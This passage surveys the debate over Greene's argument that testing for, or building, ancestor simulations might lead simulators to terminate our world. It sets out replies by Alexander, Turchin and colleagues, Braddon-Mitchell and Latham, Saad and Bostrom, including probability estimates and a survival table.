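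She probably should never have written it, either. Greene notes that someone who expects never to use such a program needs an independent reason to create it.

### How we differ from Margaret

Unlike Margaret, who wrote the rule, we can only guess what our simulators would do. Greene answers that the size of the possible loss makes up for this uncertainty, because the harm of our world ending would be many times greater than the benefit of ancestor simulations. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, and we keep the earlier 90% figure, building them is worthwhile only if simulators would end fewer than about one in 900 nesting civilisations.

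Greene does not estimate the chance that building ancestor simulations would get ours terminated, just as he gives no estimate for probes. But termination is more plausible here, because a sudden surge in demand for computing could be a problem for almost any simulator, including one who wants entertainment. A shocking probe result would matter only to simulators who need their subjects not to know the truth.

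The simulators might also allow some nesting before they step in. Greene thinks the risk would remain serious unless they allowed a very large number of levels, which probably understates his case. Suppose they allow three levels, and every civilisation above the lowest one runs a million simulations. The lowest level then contains 10<sup>18</sup> civilisations, against roughly 10<sup>12</sup> on all the levels above it. About 999,999 civilisations in every million live on the lowest level, where switching on a simulation is fatal, and the proportion would be the same with a hundred levels. Allowing more levels would reduce the risk only if each civilisation ran very few simulations, but researchers need to run many.

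One might also hope that our simulators would upload us to paradise after ending the simulation, perhaps out of a sense of duty. Greene replies that people today disagree widely about morality, so we can hardly predict what posthumans will believe. It is not even clear that creating a world like ours would be permissible. Without strong evidence for such an afterlife, he regards the idea as close to "speculative theology".

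Turchin and colleagues suggest a way to get such evidence. If choosing to terminate our own simulations is evidence that our simulators would do the same to us, then choosing to give simulated people an afterlife should be evidence that we will get one. They therefore propose that humanity allow simulations of past minds only if the simulated people are given an afterlife.

A commenter on pallas's post had made a similar suggestion, and another compared it to destroying the evidence for global warming so that everyone would predict a lower chance of catastrophe. The comparison is good because promising an afterlife to the people we simulate does nothing to bring about our own. It is a weaker objection to the advice not to build ancestor simulations, because if Margaret is simulated, not building them really does keep her alive.

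Our simulators might also differ from us. They might be reckless, or not much mind being terminated themselves. Greene finds this hard to believe of a large scientific collaboration, but he grants that the technology could become cheap enough for individuals to use. He answers that the same is true of nuclear weapons or destructive nanotechnology. Civilisations that cannot control such things die out, which is Bostrom's first option. Those that survive do so because they fear annihilation and have learned to restrain the people who would risk it.

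This comparison is much less convincing than the rest of his case. A civilisation that is careless with nuclear weapons may destroy itself, but a basement-level civilisation that ignores the danger of ancestor simulations survives unharmed and goes on to create millions of simulated worlds.

Finally, almost any technology increases the computing needed to simulate us, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets, so the argument might seem to count against all of these as well as ancestor simulations. Greene answers that even a huge computer proving theorems needs a limited and roughly predictable amount of computing, while there is no limit to the computing that unchecked nesting of simulations would need.

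That shows that ancestor simulations are riskier, but not that everything else is safe, because even a limited demand for computing power can exceed what the simulators have available. Turchin and colleagues consider overloaded computers the most probable cause of termination and give the bitcoin network as their example. They estimate that it performed about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second in 2019 and doubt that a simulator could easily fake the results.

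### The inference that we are not simulated

If Margaret expects to refrain from running the program, and her reasons would apply equally at the basement level, she should expect the Margaret there to refrain too. Then nobody runs the program and there are no simulated Margarets, so she is at the basement level. Greene thinks the same may hold for us. If advanced civilisations generally see the danger and decide against ancestor simulations, we should believe we are not in one. This supports Bostrom's second option, that almost no civilisation chooses to run many ancestor simulations. It does not require posthumans to find their ancestors boring or to have moral scruples about simulating them.

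Greene holds this conclusion tentatively, which seems right. If just one advanced civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, there are about a thousand simulated histories for every unsimulated one. Turchin and colleagues similarly argue that at least some civilisations will accept the risk, especially if the universe is infinite.

They also think we are more likely to be simulated by aliens than by our own descendants, in which case our decisions would be much weaker evidence of what our simulators decide. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. This might restore the connection, but risk-taking aliens may not reason as we do.

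The advice against building ancestor simulations holds even if this inference fails. Greene points out that if our simulators may be unlike us, refraining no longer assures us that we are unsimulated. We then have a steadier reason to fear termination, which strengthens the case for refraining. His two conclusions are therefore in tension to some extent, because the more his argument reassures us that we are unsimulated, the less dangerous building seems.

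The inference also weakens his case against probes. A probe can reveal that we are simulated only if we are. So a lower chance that we are simulated makes a probe easier to justify, provided the measurement has some value as ordinary physics.

In the earlier example with a one-in-three chance that we are simulated, the physics had to be worth 3.3 times as much as learning the truth. If the argument about builders lowers that chance to one in 3,000 and nothing else changes, the physics needs to be worth only about 0.003 times as much as learning the truth.

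Greene draws both conclusions without comparing them. He could say that his warning about probes is for people who give the simulation hypothesis a serious probability, including the physicists who want to test it. A physicist who accepted his argument about builders would have less reason to fear a probe or to expect it to find anything.

He could also point out that if most civilisations refrain from building simulations out of caution, those that go ahead either never considered the danger or accepted it. People who accept a risk to their own world may not hesitate long before ending someone else's, so the chance of termination after a discovery could be higher even though the chance that we are simulated is lower.

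## Replies and later use of the argument (2019 to 2026)

In August 2019 Scott Alexander answered Greene's newspaper essay in *Don’t Fear The Simulators*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Simulators can react to a discovery only if something is monitoring us. Alexander argues that a civilisation able to simulate billions of conscious beings could easily build a monitor that follows everything in our world, and jokes that the monitor "probably reads the New York Times". Such a monitor could detect planned experiments years ahead, then correct the flaw that physicists are about to look for or make their instruments report the wrong data.

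Physicists in unsimulated reality who tried the cosmic-ray test would presumably find no sign of a simulation, so simulators who fake that result keep their simulation closer to the history they want to study. Greene's objection that repairs take a simulation further from the real past therefore doesn't apply to this repair.

The remaining danger comes from simulators who notice a discovery but do nothing to prevent it. One of Alexander's readers, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school, suggested that our simulator might be a graduate student too. In that case, nobody would watch the runs live. A few automatic checks might stop bad runs early, and someone would look at the results a day or two later. If nobody looks until a run has finished, a discovery spoils the data but doesn't end the simulation early. For Greene's argument to apply, an automatic check would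 have to recognise the spoiled run and stop it. This case is narrow, but not absurd for research simulations that use few resources.

Faking also affects how worried we should be if a shocking result does occur. Simulators who want us ignorant will rarely let one through, so most shocking results would come from simulators who don't mind. Suppose half of all simulators would end a run after a discovery, the other half would not care, and 99% of the first half fake their results. The chance of termination after a shocking result is then about 1%, not 50%, and the total danger from running a probe falls by a factor of 100. (These figures are only illustrations.)

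This helps physicists who value the measurement as ordinary physics, but not someone who only wants to know whether we are simulated. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as that knowledge is good, a 1% chance of termination is still about ten thousand times too high to justify the test.

Alexander also points out that we are unlikely to be the first simulated civilisation to think of checking. Simulators who run thousands or millions of worlds would probably fix the flaw rather than keep destroying each world at the same stage. This is a good reply to Greene in particular, because he says that research requires a vast number of runs. Civilisations in the runs before the fix would still be exposed, but if the simulators correct the flaw after the first thousand of a million runs, that is only one civilisation in a thousand.

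His last argument is that thinking about simulations is a normal stage of culture, which simulators should expect just as they expect science or religion. Greene agrees, and for that reason thinks his own paper is safe. The argument therefore counts against the worry that philosophizing about simulations is dangerous, which Greene doesn't share, but it doesn't weaken his case against experiments.

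### Glitches and twenty quiet years

Turchin and colleagues also think speculation about simulations would probably not lead to termination, because it may be impossible to simulate the twenty-first century without including some scientists who suspect the truth. Undeniable glitches would be more serious, since they would ruin the illusion of reality. But simulators could remove glitches over many runs, or rewind and correct the simulation, so Turchin and colleagues consider termination after a discovery much less probable than termination caused by overloaded computers.

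Another of Alexander's readers remarked that rewinding the simulation wouldn't help you much if the simulators reloaded a copy from before you were born. We might lose a week of memories if they went back a week, but going back a century would remove everyone now alive, and for them that would be little different from termination.

Turchin and colleagues' confidence that simulators would remove glitches is also hard to reconcile with another part of their paper. They argue that simulations that need few resources should greatly outnumber those that need many, and they concede that glitches may be less well controlled in the first kind. If both claims are right, we should expect to be in a simulation where glitches are less well controlled.

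They also describe a test of the simulation hypothesis that had already taken place, which Samuel Alexander discussed in 2018. Radiation sometimes flips bits in computer memory. If the radiation were striking the simulators' hardware and the errors were leaking into our world, a computer's location in our world should not affect its error rate. But the rate fell significantly in a shielded underground bunker, so the errors come from radiation in our own world. By Greene's reasoning, a boring result like this one was never dangerous.

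Turchin and colleagues note that people had discussed the simulation argument for about twenty years without being terminated, and they take this as some evidence that simulators tolerate such discussion. They add that the evidence may be weak. If simulators ended nine in ten of the worlds that discussed the argument, people in the remaining worlds would still have discussed it for twenty years without being terminated.

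### Simulators who may be simulated themselves

*Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* (Braddon-Mitchell and Latham 2024, first published online in 2022) is the most detailed reply to Greene. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham offer a series of arguments, each for readers whom the previous ones have not persuaded, and claim that a probe would endanger us only if every argument were mistaken. Greene does not seem to have answered them in print, so his side has to come from his original paper.

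They first assume that our simulators live at the basement level and care only about what could happen there. They argue that if simulation is common enough for us to be simulated, there are probably several levels of it. If the basement is the first of *n* levels and we are equally likely to be on any of the others, the chance that our simulators are at the basement is 1/(*n* − 1). That chance is 100% with two levels, 50% with three, and about 11% with ten.

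Simulators who know or suspect that they are simulated themselves might be very interested in what happens when a society discovers that it is in a simulation. They might even end simulations whose inhabitants seem unlikely to find out.

The formula treats levels as equally likely, whereas Bostrom's indifference principle is based on the number of people. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that if civilisations at every level are equally able and willing to run simulations, each level contains many times more people than the one before. With three levels and a million simulations per civilisation, only about one simulated civilisation in a million has simulators who live at the basement level. On that assumption, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham could claim far more than 50%.

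Limits on computing power have the opposite effect, because the basement's hardware has to run every level. Greene suggests that simulators may prefer to use all their resources on simulations that contain no further simulations. If they do, *n* is two and our simulators are certainly at the basement. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham answer that we have very little idea where the limits lie, and that simulators would probably allow as many levels as their hardware could run, because a society that starts building simulations is interesting to study.

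Greene has a better answer, which works however many levels of simulation there are. A discovery spoils a simulation because it makes the simulation depart from the simulators' own history. Simulators who are themselves simulated but have never found out have no such discovery in their history either. If they are studying the causes of world wars, a discovery would ruin their data just as it would for simulators who are not simulated.

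Simulators who found out by experiment that they are simulated are different, since a faithful simulation of their past ought to include that discovery. Those who only suspect it might run simulations to study discovery, but Greene already makes an exception for such simulations. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham claim only that simulators are as likely to care about simulated worlds as about basement ones, which, if right, roughly halves the danger.

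### What a discovery would change

Suppose the simulators do care only about the basement level. To work out what would then spoil a run, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham distinguish three senses in which a probe can succeed. Applied to the cosmic-ray test, they are:

- The probe is causally successful if its outcome differs from what would have happened at the basement. The grid gives the rays a cubic pattern that they would otherwise lack.
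- It is apparently successful if all the visible effects of a discovery occur. The instruments show a cubic pattern, whether a grid or a faulty detector produced it.
- It is fully successful if both of these hold and the physicists know it. They know that the pattern would be absent at the basement and that it is present here.

They argue that even a fully successful test would change little outside fundamental physics. Greene himself accepts that people in a simulation still have hands and live among real trees. Such people would still face climate change, pandemics and wars, and a climate scientist or a social worker would have no new reason to change careers. If the simulators want to learn about events like Australia's war against the emus, the discovery would hardly affect what they find.

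A referee suggested to Braddon-Mitchell and Latham that people might stop feeling like free agents if they learned that other agents had made their world. They reply that most people may already believe in a creator, and that it is unclear how much this belief by itself disrupts anyone's life. They also mention early data, collected by one of them, suggesting that believing other agents control the world has very little effect on people's sense of free will.

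The comparison with religion only partly supports Braddon-Mitchell and Latham. It makes mass despair less likely, because many people already believe in a creator and would be adding another. But someone simulating the development of political systems could hardly leave religion out, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham admit that it is hard to separate the effects of belief in a creator from those of the surrounding culture. There is also no close precedent for a sudden proof that we live in a simulation, accepted by both believers and unbelievers.

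People might also respond to what they think the simulators will do next. Hanson's partygoer, for example, stops saving for retirement after coming to suspect that the party is a simulation. If enough people reasoned that way, the discovery would affect savings, investment and politics. Still, a researcher comparing a vast number of runs already has to deal with many accidental differences between them, so a modest change in behavior would not necessarily make a run useless. Greene's argument depends on a large effect, and he gives no evidence for one.

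### False discoveries

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that if the effects would be large after all, the simulators would want to see them. They imagine two laboratories at the basement level. Scientists at Greene Lab A test whether their world is a simulation. Scientists at Greene Lab B are fairly sure that it isn't, but they run simulations and want to know what would happen if Lab A announced convincing but mistaken evidence that it is.

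Lab B can learn how people in an unsimulated world would react to a false discovery that they are simulated by watching a simulated version of Lab A. If the simulated lab makes a real discovery, the social consequences should be much the same, because people respond to what they believe, so Lab B can use the real discovery to start the events it wants to study. Since the scientists in Lab B cannot be certain that they are unsimulated, they might also want to know how a real discovery would turn out.

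This undermines the idea that a discovery must make a run irrelevant to the basement. It does less to show that simulators would keep a run they had started for another purpose. If patients in a drug trial find out who is taking the placebo, the researchers could study the effects of finding out, but they have still lost the trial they wanted. Also, if the flaw is in the simulated physics, many runs will contain the same discovery at about the same date, and the simulators will soon have all the examples they need.

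Continuing a spoiled simulation might take very few resources. Whether the simulators would shut it down depends on how scarce computing power is for them, which is unknown and also limits the number of levels of simulation.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also consider the danger that the program fails without the simulators doing anything. A test might put the simulation into a state its programmers never planned for, so that it crashes or the universe turns into gas or ooze. They reply that this would be terrible programming, and that a badly written simulation could fail in many circumstances. They seem to be right about the cosmic-ray test, because the rays arrive whether or not anyone maps them. An experiment that forces the program to fill in unusual detail might carry more risk, but so might many ordinary physics experiments.

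### Precaution in both directions

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude, "let's probe away". They argue that a remote chance of destruction is not a reason to avoid probing, because simulators might equally terminate worlds that never run a probe. A rule of avoiding every possible catastrophe would then require us both to probe and not to probe, so it cannot guide our choice.

This objection works against a rule that counts every possible danger equally. Greene can answer, in line with his reply about Pascal's Wager, that the two dangers need not be equally likely. But his evidence about simulators' motives is limited, because it comes from the research practices of a single species, humans.

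The stakes are so high that neither side can easily win by argument alone. Suppose you are 90% confident in each of four independent arguments that a discovery is safe. The chance that all four are wrong is still one in 10,000. If the simulation would then be shut down, that risk is about a hundred times too high for someone who values only the knowledge and thinks the end of the world would be a million times worse than going without it. But an equal chance that refusing to probe would doom us cancels this out. At probabilities this small, nobody has a good way to tell which danger is larger.

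### Termination in work on existential risk

By 2023 termination had a place in broader studies of catastrophe. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, lists six things that might trigger it and that we may be able to influence:

- We use too much computing power.
- The simulators have moral objections to what is happening, such as the amount of suffering.
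- We create a superintelligent system, or come close, and the simulators fear that it will escape.
- We stop being useful for research or entertainment.
- We meet the victory condition, if the simulation is a game.
- We find out that we are simulated.

For the last of these Saad cites Greene on one side and Alexander and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham on the other, without choosing between them.

Saad adds that termination matters even if we can do nothing about it. A small constant yearly risk lowers the expected value of the future, especially the distant future. If the yearly risk is *s*, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *s*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Saad infers that the risk weakens the case for longtermism, the view that we should give priority to improving the far future.

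The size of this effect depends on how likely we are to be simulated, since nobody can terminate an unsimulated world. The table assumes a yearly termination risk of one in 10,000, chosen only for illustration, and leaves out all other dangers.

| Years from now | Chance of lasting that long if we are simulated | Chance if there is one chance in three that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 96.8% |
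| 10,000 | 36.8% | 78.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 66.7% |

The chance in the last column never falls below two thirds, however far ahead we look. If the future is worth the same whether or not we are simulated, termination removes at most a third of its expected value. Saad's discount is severe only for someone who is nearly certain that we are simulated, or who thinks the yearly risk applies even if we are not.

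Saad also says that termination could be the better outcome if the future were otherwise going to contain immense suffering with nothing to make up for it. Deliberately triggering termination might then be a way out. Saad warns strongly against trying this too soon, and compares it to jumping off a slowly leaking ship. Even if jumping now looks like the best option, it may be wiser to wait in case someone fixes the leak.

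The same reasoning gives Greene a partial answer to the argument that precaution can also favor testing. Physicists can usually run a postponed test later, but they cannot undo a shocking result, so waiting is safer unless the simulators have set a deadline.

Harris uses Greene's other argument, about the danger of building ancestor simulations, to support Bostrom's second option. A civilisation that runs simulations should expect some of their inhabitants to run their own, and so on, until one of these overloads a computer at a lower level. Even a civilisation that could safely run one level of simulations might therefore start a chain that destroys it. Harris adds that each civilisation has a selfish reason to refrain whatever the others do, unlike countries that would each rather let others pay to prevent climate change. As with Greene's version, though, a civilisation confident that it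 is not itself simulated has little reason to worry.

Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) questions whether termination would harm us at all. According to his theory, what you should expect to experience next depends on your present state as an observer, not on the machine running you. Shutting down a closed simulation would therefore leave its inhabitants' expectations essentially unchanged, and would hurt them no more than destroying a film hurts its characters.

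*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls this a counterintuitive prediction that depends on the theory. The prediction gives Greene's critics little practical help, because even 99% confidence in the theory reduces the expected loss only by a factor of 100.

### Bostrom's verdict

In the 2025 version of his FAQ, Bostrom, whose argument began the debate, accepts the reasoning behind Greene's warning. If some experiment would give us clear evidence one way or the other, he writes, "we should probably not do it". He also agrees with Greene that philosophical arguments are safe.

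But he doubts that anyone can design such an experiment, for much the same reason as Alexander. Besides faking the results, simulators could edit the memories of anyone who saw something suspicious, or run the simulation again from a saved point. Bostrom notes that our brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of anomalies. Advanced simulators should be able to hide anomalies at least as well.

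This doubt makes the warning less urgent than Bostrom's agreement with Greene suggests. If simulators can hide the truth whenever they want, they were probably willing to let us have any clear evidence we get. Bostrom's examples of decisive evidence are of this kind. A window might pop up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation, or the simulators might bring you up to their level of reality. We would have little reason to expect them to end the simulation because we read a message they had sent. The advice not to run a decisive test matters mainly if our simulators want us ignorant but are too careless, or too short of resources, to keep us that way.

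Bostrom also describes how we could learn more without a probe. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, his first option would become less likely, and the other two, including the simulation hypothesis, more likely. A basement-level civilisation could have the same experience, so this evidence would not make our history differ from a real one.

Researchers have continued to propose looking for physical signs of a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* lists rounding errors in the execution of physical laws as a possible trace, and describes such traces as by-products of the program rather than messages from its makers. Bostrom expects capable simulators to remove or conceal such by-products. However, he limits his claim to what we could detect at our current level of ability, so a civilisation with much better instruments would have to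 reconsider Greene's warning.
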